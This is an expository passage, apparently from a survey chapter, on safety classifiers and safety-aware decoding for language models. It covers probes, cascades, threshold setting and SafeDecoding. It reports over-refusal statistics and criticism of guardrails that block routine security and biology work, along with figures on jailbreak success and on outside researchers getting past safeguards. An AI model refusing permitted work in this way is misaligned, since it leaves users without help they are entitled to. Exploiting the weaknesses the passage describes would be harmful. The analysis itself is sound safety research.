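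However, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, though the paper doesn't report how many more. The researchers set all three thresholds to refuse 0.1% of ordinary WildChat conversations, which made the classifiers look equally strict on average. Only a small share of those conversations are about science, so the average hid the probe's extra mistakes.

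### Averaging out a single alarming token

A probe that acts on each token separately can stop a harmless answer because of a single spike. Suppose the probe gives 15 tokens in a row of a harmless chemistry answer a logit of −4, a 1.8% probability of harm. The next token names a toxic substance and gets a logit of 6, a 99.8% probability. With a threshold of 50%, the system would stop the answer at that word.

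Cunningham and colleagues instead average the logits over the last 16 tokens. In this example the average is (15 × −4 + 6)/16 = −3.375, which corresponds to a probability of 3.3%, so the answer continues.

Averaging also delays the response to real harm. If the answer had turned harmful at that word and every later token also had a logit of 6, the average would first exceed zero at the seventh harmful token, where it is (9 × −4 + 7 × 6)/16 = 0.375, a probability of 59%. Without averaging, the system would have stopped at the first harmful token, six tokens earlier. That delay matters little if the harmful answer is several paragraphs of laboratory instructions, but it would matter more for a threat or a slur, which may be complete within six tokens.

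The probe worked best with a window of about 16 tokens, and shorter or much longer windows let more attacks through. In live use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, a weighted mix of the latest logit and the previous average, so it stores only one number instead of the last 16 logits. With a weight of one-sixteenth on the newest logit, the spike in the example would again give −3.375.

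### Leaving harmless openings unpunished

Cunningham and colleagues had the same problem as Sharma and colleagues, because their labels also applied to whole exchanges. They kept those labels but changed how much each token counts in training.

Training works by penalising wrong predictions. The penalty at each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, so a confident mistake costs a lot. An ordinary loss would average these penalties equally over the exchange. The softmax-weighted loss gives token *t* a weight of

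w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / (the sum of e^(z/τ) over all tokens)

where z_t is the averaged logit at that token and τ is a temperature, which they set to 1. This is the softmax function again, and here it gives nearly all the weight to the tokens where the probe most strongly predicts harm.

Suppose a harmful exchange has three scored tokens. The first two belong to a harmless opening and have logits of −4, and the third, where the harm begins, has a logit of 2. Because the exchange is labeled "harmful", the penalties are 4.02, 4.02 and 0.13. Their plain average is 2.72, nearly all of it from the opening, so training on it would push the probe to raise its score for harmless text. Softmax weights of 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995 reduce the total penalty to 0.15, so the probe is barely penalized for scoring the opening as harmless.

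For a harmless exchange with the same three logits, the weighting raises the loss instead. The two low scores are now correct, and the high one is a false alarm with a penalty of 2.13. A plain average would give a loss of 0.72, but the softmax-weighted total is 2.12, almost three times as much. Cunningham and colleagues wanted this asymmetry because a single flag during streaming blocks everything that follows. The weights always add up to one, so a harmful exchange that scores −4 throughout still gets the full penalty of 4.02.

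Weighting and averaging each reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them reduced it further. The combination also allowed fewer successful attacks than the highest-score-so-far method that Sharma and colleagues had used. All these versions refused the same share of ordinary conversations, so a better loss meant fewer successful attacks.

### The two-stage cascade

In a cascade, a lightweight first classifier checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one. A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't block the user, so the developer can set that stage's threshold low.

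Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The second stage was based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was about a third of its size. The small model processed all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to the second stage. Since it needed about a third as much compute for the same traffic, it used about 77% of the total compute (0.33 out of 0.33 + 0.10). Replacing it with a probe removes most of that compute.

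The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe scores every exchange as the model writes and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier made from Haiku 4.5. For these cases the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −5, the combined logit is −1.15, a probability of 24%, and at a threshold of 50% the answer would continue. If the classifier's logit were −1, the combined logit would be 0.65, or 66%, and the system would stop the answer. Combining the scores works better than using the classifier alone because the two make different mistakes. On attack attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

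Of every million exchanges, the probe escalates about 55,000 and the system refuses about 500, so more than 99% of escalated exchanges are not refused. This filtering reduces the problem with scientific requests but may not remove it, because the probe still contributes 55% of the final score.

Google uses a similar design on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts a request if the probe's score is very low, blocks it if the score is very high, and consults a language model only in between. It consulted the language model about 8% of the time, and made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Unlike Anthropic's system, it can block a request on the probe's score alone, so a harmless request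 that the probe scores very high is refused without a second check.

Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts did badly on long ones. They studied only inputs, but the problem should also affect long answers. If a probe averages over a whole document, a harmful passage of a few hundred tokens barely changes the score. One common design that weights tokens by importance instead flagged too many harmless long documents. Taking the highest score, or the highest average over a window of ten tokens, worked better.

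Anthropic also uses a probe followed by a classifier for the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. When the model launched in June 2026, one security researcher said that asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the safeguards. A cascade reduces the compute a filter needs and can make it more accurate, but how much it blocks still depends on the policy and the thresholds.

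### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system with three earlier ones. In the compute column, 100 is the compute used by the older design, which has separate input and output classifiers.

| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand test queries | Vulnerabilities found / test queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 | 13 / 695,000 |
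| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 | 2 / 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 | 5 / 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 | 1 / 198,000 |

The reduction in computation is the clearest result. The final system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier, and Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that it adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. Some of the saving came from newer models and better engineering. The first cascade reduced computation 5.4-fold compared with the exchange classifier, but an updated second-stage classifier alone would have given a threefold reduction.

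The evidence on security is weaker, because the last system's rate depends on a single vulnerability. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on that system, and none found an attack that made it answer all eight questions in the required detail. Paid testers also found no such attack against the cascade of two language models, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, using substantial effort and automated tools. Paid testers' failure to find an attack therefore doesn't prove that none exists.

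The paper compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025, which Anthropic calls an 87% drop. But the paper's own table gives 0.073% for the older design, and measured against that figure the drop is about 32%.

The two figures for the older design come from different classifiers and different measurements. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, but the sample was small enough for chance to play a large part. A newer pair of classifiers with the same structure refused 0.073% of all production traffic. Their policy covered all four kinds of weapon, and their thresholds allowed only 0.1% refusals on WildChat, whereas Sharma and colleagues had accepted up to 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on its longer conversations. Much of the apparent improvement since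 2025 therefore came before Cunningham and colleagues changed the design.

The final system refuses more than the two systems before it, at about 500 exchanges per million (0.05%) against 360 for the cascade of two language models. The probe may be the cause, but this isn't certain because Cunningham and colleagues measured the systems at different times and on traffic to different models. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. That figure counts every query the system would have refused, including real attempts to get weapons information, so the rate of false blocks must be somewhat lower.

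### A second check before blocking

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *FreoStream*, try to reduce early stops by predicting the rest of the answer. They start with the smallest Qwen3Guard Stream model (0.6 billion parameters). Guards like this often react to single words, so one may stop at "overdose" in "how to overdose" even when the answer is about preventing overdoses.

In FreoStream, a flagged token starts a second check instead of stopping the answer. The same small model, with an added set of trained parameters, summarises how the answer is likely to continue, reasons about whether the whole answer would be harmful, and gives a verdict. The system blocks the answer only if this verdict is also "unsafe". To train the second check, the researchers collected 6,240 answers that a larger guard had flagged, some of them wrongly. GPT-4o predicted the rest of each answer, and Claude Sonnet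 4.6 helped remove predictions that didn't match what actually followed.

Wang and colleagues tested guards on answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They measured over-refusal on four sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous, excluding cases where the guarded model itself had refused. They tested attacks using four published kinds of jailbreak. The table gives averages over the four sets, and lower is better in every column.

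| Guard | Over-refusal, GPT-4o | Over-refusal, DeepSeek-R1 | Successful attacks, GPT-4o | Successful attacks, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, finished answers | 17.1% | 15.7% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3Guard Stream 0.6B | 28.4% | 19.4% | 17.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3Guard Stream 8B | 11.4% | 11.3% | 24.0% | 15.9% |
| FreoStream | 7.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% | 6.4% |

The first two rows compare guards of the same size and family, one that scores finished answers and a streaming one that scores prefixes. The streaming guard blocked many more harmless answers, but it also stopped many more attacks, so its greater strictness explains part of the difference.

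FreoStream cut over-refusal by three-quarters for GPT-4o and by half for DeepSeek-R1. This gain came from the second check. When the researchers removed it, over-refusal for GPT-4o went back up to 28.7%. The second check can only cancel blocks, so it can't catch harm that the first guard missed. The fall in successful attacks came from extra training of the first guard. Some of the training examples came from OR-Bench, a large collection of harmless questions that models tend to refuse, and one of the four tests is a harder set from the same source, so FreoStream's advantage on that test may be inflated. However, its over-refusal also fell on the other three. All four tests use questions chosen to provoke mistakes, so these percentages are much higher than the rates in ordinary use.

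The second check may write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning, and it runs in parallel while the model continues. Wang and colleagues describe the total time as "comparable" to that of the original guard, though they acknowledge some added delay. If the text stays on screen during the second check, a harmful answer can run longer before the system stops it. The researchers measured how many attacks succeed but not how much harmful text a user reads before a block.

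### A guard inside the model

*PGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, uses the guarded model's activations as Anthropic's probe does, but processes them with a small neural network. It combines activations from three layers and can weight the layers differently at each token. One version scores each token separately, and two others keep a running summary of earlier tokens. The training data is labeled by segment, which is more precise than one label for the whole answer and takes less work than labeling every token.

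Keeping a summary raised the average F1 on answers. For guards on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, it was 0.795 for the version without a summary, and 0.833 and 0.860 for the two versions with one. The guards' scores were also steadier with a summary. With one type of summary, the score stayed above 0.5 for at least 20 tokens in a row in nearly all flagged cases, so a single spike rarely caused the flag.

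On a model with 122 billion parameters, PGuard slowed output by 0.82% to 2.26% and delayed the first token by at most 1.5%. The overhead is low partly because PGuard computes a score only once every ten tokens, so the model may write up to nine more tokens after a harmful one before the next check.

Of the unsafe answers that PGuard detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the answer. This figure excludes the harmful answers it missed. The high rate may also partly reflect the test material. If most of the answers are harmful from the first token, a guard can flag them early by classifying the question, as HaloGuard did at first, and PGuard's activations also contain information about the question. A test with answers that turn harmful halfway through would show whether PGuard responds to the answer itself.

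PGuard wrongly blocks more answers than the best separate guards do. On answers to the harmless questions in XSTest and OR-Bench, its versions blocked 4.2% to 7.1%, compared with 0.45% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard Stream. On answers from WildChat, they blocked 4.4% to 5.4%, compared with 1.9%. The WildChat rates are far above the 0.1% that Anthropic allowed on that collection, but PGuard's policy covers 29 categories, including insults and unqualified medical advice, while Anthropic's covers only weapons capable of mass harm.

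*PGuard* also tests a cascade in which a larger guard, YuFeng-XGuard, reviews whatever PGuard flags. On Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, PGuard alone blocked 0.215% of the answers and YuFeng-XGuard alone blocked 0.144%. The cascade blocked 0.056%, or 16 answers, because it blocks an answer only when both guards flag it. YuFeng-XGuard reviewed only about one answer in 465.

On a test built from jailbreak prompts, YuFeng-XGuard's review removed PGuard's only false block among the answers but left the detection rate at 86.4%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 22 harmful answers, of which PGuard missed three. YuFeng-XGuard never received those three, so the cascade missed them too.

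## Setting the threshold: base rates, costs and the safety margin

Lowering a classifier's threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones, so the developer has to decide which mistakes to accept. For the gravest kinds of misuse, such as help with weapons, requests are so rare that most of the text even a very accurate classifier blocks is harmless.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

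Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, each a question and its answer, and ten of them are harmful. Its classifier blocks 95% of the harmful exchanges and 0.05% of the harmless ones (about the refusal rate Anthropic measured for its latest system). On average, it blocks 9.5 harmful exchanges and about 500 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks (9.5 out of 509.5) are correct.

In general, if a share π of exchanges is harmful, and the classifier flags a share *r* of those and a share *f* of the harmless ones, then the share of blocks that are right, called the precision, is

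πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

People tend to look at *r* and *f* and forget π. This is the base-rate fallacy. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a paper on detecting malicious computer commands, borrows an example from the security researcher Stefan Axelsson. A disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Even if the test never misses a case, screening 10,000 people will flag the one who is ill and about 100 who aren't, so someone who tests positive has roughly a 1% chance of being ill.

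Catching more harmful exchanges barely improves precision. If the classifier in the first example caught all ten, only 2.0% of its blocks would be correct, up from 1.9%. For half the blocks to be correct, it could flag no more than about one harmless exchange in 105,000, roughly a fiftieth of its current rate. *ConformalGuard* (2026) describes an email filter with the same problem. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it sends 500 legitimate emails a day to human analysts, and at 1.5% it sends 750. That half-point difference would look trivial on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad emails.

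The base rate also depends on what the policy forbids. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of real use, using a definition much broader than weapons. At that rate, the classifier above would make 76,000 correct blocks and 460 wrong ones, but a guard with a broad policy usually makes more mistakes on harmless text. PGuard, which covers 29 categories, wrongly blocked about 5% of WildChat answers. At that error rate, there would be 46,000 wrong blocks, and 62% of all blocks would be correct.

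### Rates per query, per session and per test question

A false-block rate of 0.05% applies to each exchange, so the chance of at least one false block grows over a session. If the errors are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 4.9%, over 100 exchanges. Over 1,000 exchanges, which a coding agent might get through in one long job, it is 39%.

The errors probably aren't independent, because someone whose work resembles the forbidden subject will trigger the filter repeatedly. Suppose one user in 100 has a false-block rate of 5% per exchange and everyone else has none. The average is still 0.05%, but now only about 1% of 100-exchange sessions contain a false block, and those contain five on average. The same average rate can therefore mean occasional false blocks for everyone or a product that a few people can't use.

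Anthropic's two headline figures also shouldn't be compared directly because they use different units. Sharma and colleagues report 0.38 percentage points as a share of conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% as a share of queries. If a typical conversation contained eight queries, 0.05% per query would be about 0.4% per conversation, and the improvement would disappear. The comparison is fairer if the 2025 test scored only one exchange per conversation.

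Rates on benchmark questions are different again, because test writers choose questions that are likely to cause mistakes. To relate these rates to ordinary use, one has to multiply them by how often such questions occur. For missed harm, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse in each category by that category's frequency in WildChat, and finds that even rough frequencies can change which failures look serious.

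The same calculation applies to false blocks. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers blocked 26% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA, so a chemist asking similar questions might have about one in four blocked. If one exchange in 10,000 were a question of that sort, these blocks would add only 26 per million exchanges, too few to notice in an overall rate.

### Weighing the two mistakes

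How many false blocks are worth accepting depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an exchange is harmful, C_fb the cost of a false block and C_mh the cost of a missed harm. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fb, and letting the exchange through has an expected cost of p × C_mh. Blocking is cheaper when

p > C_fb / (C_fb + C_mh)

This is the standard rule from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), simplified by assuming that correct decisions carry no penalty. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false block, the threshold is 1%, and the system should block even an exchange that is 98% likely to be harmless.

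In Elkan's example, a bank's threshold for refusing a card payment depends on the amount. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%.

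The threshold should be much lower when a missed harm could be catastrophic. If a missed harm is a million times as bad as a false block, the threshold is about one in a million. In the example of ten harmful exchanges in a million, an exchange has a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful before the classifier runs, which is ten times the threshold. The system would have to block everything except exchanges that the classifier could identify as much safer than average. Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how harmful a chatbot-assisted attack would be, and a tenfold error in that estimate changes the threshold about tenfold, so the rule is more useful for deciding which way to move the threshold than for setting its exact value.

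Elkan also warns that all costs must be measured against the same baseline. For a chatbot, the sensible baseline is what would happen if the system blocked the request. When an attacker can get the same help from another model, failing to block the answer adds very little harm, however alarming the answer looks.

The rule requires a true probability, and a classifier's score usually isn't one. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples scores responses as if half of them were harmful. Elkan shows how to correct for this if the proportion of harmful examples is the only thing that differs between training and use. For this classifier, the correction multiplies the odds implied by the score by the real odds of harm. A score of .95 implies odds of 19 to 1. If the real odds are 1 to 100,000, the corrected odds are 19 to 100,000, a probability of about 0.02%.

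In practice, developers often skip the correction and search for a threshold that works on test data. Kramár and colleagues did this for the probes that Google's Gemini uses to detect requests for cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. They accept occasionally flagging a harmless security question, but want almost never to flag ordinary users. The validation data they list contains no harmless security questions, so the weight of 2 affected only the final test scores, not the threshold.

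The formula weights the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the missed-attack rate, but because attacks are rare, it can still penalize one missed attack far more than one false alarm. If one request in 100,000 were an attack, an extra percentage point of false alarms would block 10,000 more requests per million. Ten extra points of missed attacks, which get the same penalty, would let through one more attack. The formula would therefore treat one missed attack as being as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

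An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With that weight, the probe the team eventually selected missed 16.7% of short attacks and flagged 0.21% of ordinary short prompts and 2.01% of harmless security questions. Kramár and colleagues thought this let too many attacks through and raised the weight to 5. The probe then missed 8.6% of short attacks, about half as many, but flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 6.71% of harmless security questions, more than three times as many of each.

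### Calibrating on ordinary conversations

A developer who can't quantify the harm of either mistake can instead choose what share of ordinary conversations to flag. Cunningham and colleagues chose 0.1% of WildChat. To apply that rate to a sample of 10,000 conversations, the developer scores them all and sets the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. The developer doesn't have to label the sample, because nearly all of it is harmless.

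Comparing classifiers at a fixed, low false-positive rate can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested language models as safety classifiers with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning made the models more accurate overall, but they caught more harm without it at the strict false-positive rates that live systems need, often below 1%.

Ten flagged conversations are a weak basis for a threshold, because a sample of 10,000 could easily contain ten flags if the true rate were anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%. *ConformalGuard* proposes conformal prediction, which accounts for sample size. The system compares each new text with a set of harmless texts and blocks it only if very few of them scored at least as high. With 9,999 harmless texts and a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is nine.

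This keeps the average false-block rate at or below the target if new harmless texts come from the same mixture as the examples, but real traffic may have a different mixture. Two of Anthropic's systems, both set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. Both rates were below 0.1%, but the method does not guarantee that when the mixture changes.

Calibrating a filter to an overall rate also hides who gets blocked, as it did when Anthropic's probe made extra mistakes on scientific requests. Suppose 1% of conversations are about biology, and a filter blocks 8% of those and 0.02% of the rest. Its overall rate is about 0.1%, which meets the target, yet a biologist who starts 20 biology conversations in a day has an 81% chance of at least one block if the errors are independent. Lowering the rate on all other topics to zero would cut the overall rate to 0.08% without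 changing the biologist's risk.

Kramár and colleagues measured a gap like this in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to act as a classifier. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14.09% of harmless security questions, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax had worked. It also flagged 19.67% of longer harmless conversations about security. A developer who measured only the rate on ordinary short prompts would think the classifier ready for release.

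### Anthropic's safety margin

According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably benign, and calls this band the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

The margin is also meant to protect against jailbreaks, many of which are narrow and unblock a single behaviour. With a wide margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches requests that Anthropic considers unlikely to be harmful, and has to get much further to reach the dangerous ones.

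In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four bands.

| Band | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
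| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as the safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs, education | Allow; any blocks are probably false positives |

The safety margin lies mostly in the low-risk band and extends into benign use. Anthropic separates prohibited from high-risk uses by whether attackers gain far more from them than defenders do, and admits that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading detection. It says that legitimate and harmful requests in the high-risk band differ in who is asking and with what authorisation, which a classifier usually can't tell from the text.

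When Fable 5 turns away a professional penetration tester, the block is therefore not a false positive, because the policy is to block that work. A model with a very precise classifier could have a false-block rate close to zero and still be useless to that person. The boundary also moves over time, because finding a certain kind of flaw with Fable 5 drops from the high-risk band to the low-risk one once other models can find it.

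### Who pays for the margin

Anthropic defends the margin mainly on the grounds that it let everyone outside the blocked fields get the model sooner. Blocked requests also go to a less capable model, so a false block does less harm than a refusal. Anthropic found in tests that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they couldn't find elsewhere. That makes C_mh very large, so the cost rule gives a very low threshold. Even after narrowing the filter in August, Anthropic described the model as not yet usable for professional biology research.

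The argument is weaker for routine security work. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of practitioners signed an open letter in June. The letter criticized the US government, which had put export controls on Fable 5 three days after its launch, when officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. But the signatories also called the model's guardrails oversensitive and said that IT and security workers could not do basic defensive tasks on launch day. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, said that defenders need to be able to ask an AI to fix the bugs in a file and write tests for the fix.

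Anthropic's own tests support part of this. Several weaker models, including older Anthropic ones, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found, according to the Amazon report, so that miss added almost no harm. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledges that it flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company had withdrawn the model for all users from 12 June until 1 July because of the government's order. For a developer, the consequences of a miss include how officials respond, even if the answer was harmless, and that also pushes the threshold down.

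Anthropic conceded at launch that the guardrails were "still stricter than would be ideal", SC Media reported. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told the same outlet that such protections are "speed bumps rather than barricades", which slow attackers but are unlikely to stop patient ones. If he is right, a wide safety margin protects less against the most dangerous people than its size suggests, while it fully restricts defenders with an ordinary bug to fix, who have no reason to spend days looking for a way round it.

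The cost rule can't settle whether a safety margin is fair, because it adds up the harm and inconvenience to everyone as if they all fell on one person. A margin can be worthwhile overall and still put nearly all the inconvenience on biologists and security staff, whose work might do the most to prevent those harms. The case for a margin is fairly strong in biology, where the possible harm is far larger and Anthropic found abilities that people couldn't get elsewhere, but much weaker for debugging.

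## Changing the probabilities of the next token

Safety-aware decoding changes the probabilities of the candidate tokens to steer the answer towards something safer, instead of blocking it. The user still gets a reply, which may be a refusal, a vaguer answer or one as good as the original.

A grammar changes the probabilities of the next token based on each token's form, while the methods in this section change them based on an estimate of whether the token leads towards harm.

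### SafeDecoding

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that when a jailbreak succeeds, the model's most probable first token is a compliant one such as "Sure", but tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", are still among the most probable candidates. The system therefore only has to make the refusal tokens more probable.

It does this with a second copy of the model, called the expert. The researchers collected 36 harmful questions from 18 categories, had the original model answer them, kept only the answers that GPT-4 judged to be refusals, and fine-tuned the copy on those. All the training examples they describe are refusals, so none of them teaches the expert when to help.

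Both models then read the user's conversation and rank the possible next tokens. The system goes down the two rankings until they share at least five tokens and discards all the others. Each shared token *x* gets a new score:

P(x) = p_original(x) + α × (p_expert(x) − p_original(x))

The system rescales these scores so that they add up to one. The strength α sets how far the scores move from the original model's probabilities towards the expert's. At 0 they are the original model's probabilities, and at 1 they are the expert's. Xu and colleagues used 3, which moves the scores well past the expert's probabilities and exaggerates every difference between the two models.

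Suppose a jailbreak has raised the original model's probability for "Sure" to .80 and left "Sorry" at .05, while the expert gives them .30 and .50. At a strength of 3, "Sure" scores .80 − 1.50 = −.70 and "Sorry" scores .05 + 1.35 = 1.40. In the experiments, the system always chose the highest-scoring token, so the answer would begin with "Sorry".

The system corrects only the first two tokens, and the original model generates the rest. Xu and colleagues expected that correcting every token would make answers overly conservative and slow the model down. Correcting two is often enough because the opening of an answer largely determines whether the rest complies with the request.

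SafeDecoding reduced the success rates of six published jailbreaks on Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023 with weak safety training, from between 40% and 100% to at most 9%. On Llama 2, which refuses more readily, it reduced the highest success rate from 32% to 4%. It increased the time per token by 3% to 7%. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary tasks such as writing, maths and coding, fell by about 1% for Vicuna and 5% for Llama 2.

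The researchers also found that in 31 of 250 responses the model refused a harmful request and then complied with it. They call these cases rare, but 12% is a high failure rate for a safeguard. The method steers only two tokens, and after them it does nothing to keep the model refusing.

### How the push refuses harmless requests

MT-Bench is a weak test of over-refusal because few of its tasks sound dangerous. Over-refusal is more of a risk with harmless questions that do, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" Suppose the original model gives "To" a probability of .70 and "Sorry" .10, and the expert gives them .55 and .25. At a strength of 3, "To" scores .70 − 3 × .15 = .25 and "Sorry" scores .10 + 3 × .15 = .55, so the system begins a refusal, although either model alone would most likely have answered. In this example, any strength above 2 has the same effect.

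The mistake is also hard to undo. The ordinary model generates the text from the third token on, but it has to continue from an apology. Because the opening strongly influences the rest of the answer, changing two tokens is enough to stop many attacks, but a wrong change there ruins the whole answer.

Later papers used XSTest to measure over-refusal. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how many safe questions a model refused. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of all questions, safe and unsafe, that the model handled wrongly.

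| Model | Measured by | Measure on XSTest | No defence | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | Xu, Zhang and colleagues | Safe questions refused | 1% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 70 billion | Xu, Zhang and colleagues | Safe questions refused | 3% | 16% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | Shen and colleagues | All questions handled wrongly | 14.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Shen and colleagues | All questions handled wrongly | 15.6% | 14.9% |
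| Qwen3, 8 billion | Shen and colleagues | All questions handled wrongly | 13.6% | 22.0% |

How much SafeDecoding increases over-refusal depends on the model. Llama 3.1 did about as well on XSTest with SafeDecoding as without it, while the large Qwen3 model went from refusing almost none of the safe questions to refusing a fifth of them. On FalseReject, which contains only harmless requests that look harmful, Vicuna's score dropped from 79.2 to 49.9 and the smaller Qwen3 model's from 60.0 to 49.9 (higher is better).

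Shen and colleagues also report that accuracy on school maths problems fell from 93.2% to 82.3% with the smaller Qwen3. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found a drop of only two points on the same test with the larger one. Changing the probabilities of the first two tokens shouldn't harm arithmetic much. Shen and colleagues attribute the loss to the correction's fixed strength and its uniform application to all tokens. If they corrected every token of the answer, they tested a harsher method than the original.

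There is some evidence that steering the whole answer increases over-refusal. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also tested SecDecoding, a 2025 method that uses small models to steer every token. With it, the larger Qwen3 refused 42% of safe XSTest questions, twice as many as with SafeDecoding, although jailbreaks succeeded less often (22% against 32%). On the DeepSeek model, SecDecoding barely changed refusals or successful attacks.

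Shen and colleagues tried a range of fixed strengths and found none that gave both high safety and high usefulness, so their method varies the strength and switches the correction on and off. Before answering, the model rates the request's risk from 0 to 10. The strength is 0.9 if the rating is above 5, and otherwise 0.1. During the answer, the system measures how far the two models' probabilities differ at each token and keeps a running total in which older differences count less. It corrects a token only when the total passes a threshold.

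This restored the smaller Qwen3's maths score to 93.3%, but its FalseReject score was 45.1, even lower than with plain SafeDecoding. The correction switches on when the two models disagree about safety, which they seldom do on maths problems but tend to do on harmless requests that look harmful.

### The chance that an answer ends safely

SafeDecoding compares two models' probabilities for the next token, whereas the value function gives the probability that the finished answer will be safe, given the request and the tokens so far. This probability assumes that the original model writes the rest of the answer without interference. A value of 0.9 after the tenth token means that nine out of ten completions from that point would be safe.

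The most direct way to estimate a candidate token's value is to generate a continuation from it and score the result. The system does this for each candidate and keeps the token with the best score. *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads* (Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues, 2024) reports that this requires 8.62 to 15.35 times as much computation as ordinary decoding, because the model writes many tokens for each one it keeps. Using a much smaller model to draft the continuations made decoding 2.2 to 12.15 times faster on the paper's two tasks, one of which was writing harmless replies to provocative users.

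A small network trained to predict the value removes the need to write continuations. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, sampled 16 or 24 answers to each of 5,000 prompts and had another model label each one safe or unsafe. They then trained a three-layer network to predict the label from the main model's activations, as a linear probe does with one layer. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier estimates nearly the same thing, but it predicts harm instead of safety and uses the estimate to stop the answer. Here, the system uses the estimate to check each candidate token before adding it to the text.

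### Three rules for using the value

Suppose the model is choosing among three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The value, or the chance that the answer will be safe, is 0.4 after A, 0.9 after B and 0.95 after C. If the token probabilities are left unchanged, the overall chance of a safe answer is the average of these values weighted by the probabilities, 0.24 + 0.27 + 0.095, or about 61%.

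Controlled decoding, from 2023, multiplies each token's probability by e^(λV), where V is the token's value and λ is the strength, and rescales the results so they sum to 1. With λ = 2, A's probability falls to 0.350, B's rises to 0.475 and C's to 0.175, and the chance of a safe answer rises to 73%. This formula gives the best trade-off between raising the average value and staying close to the original probabilities, when closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure.

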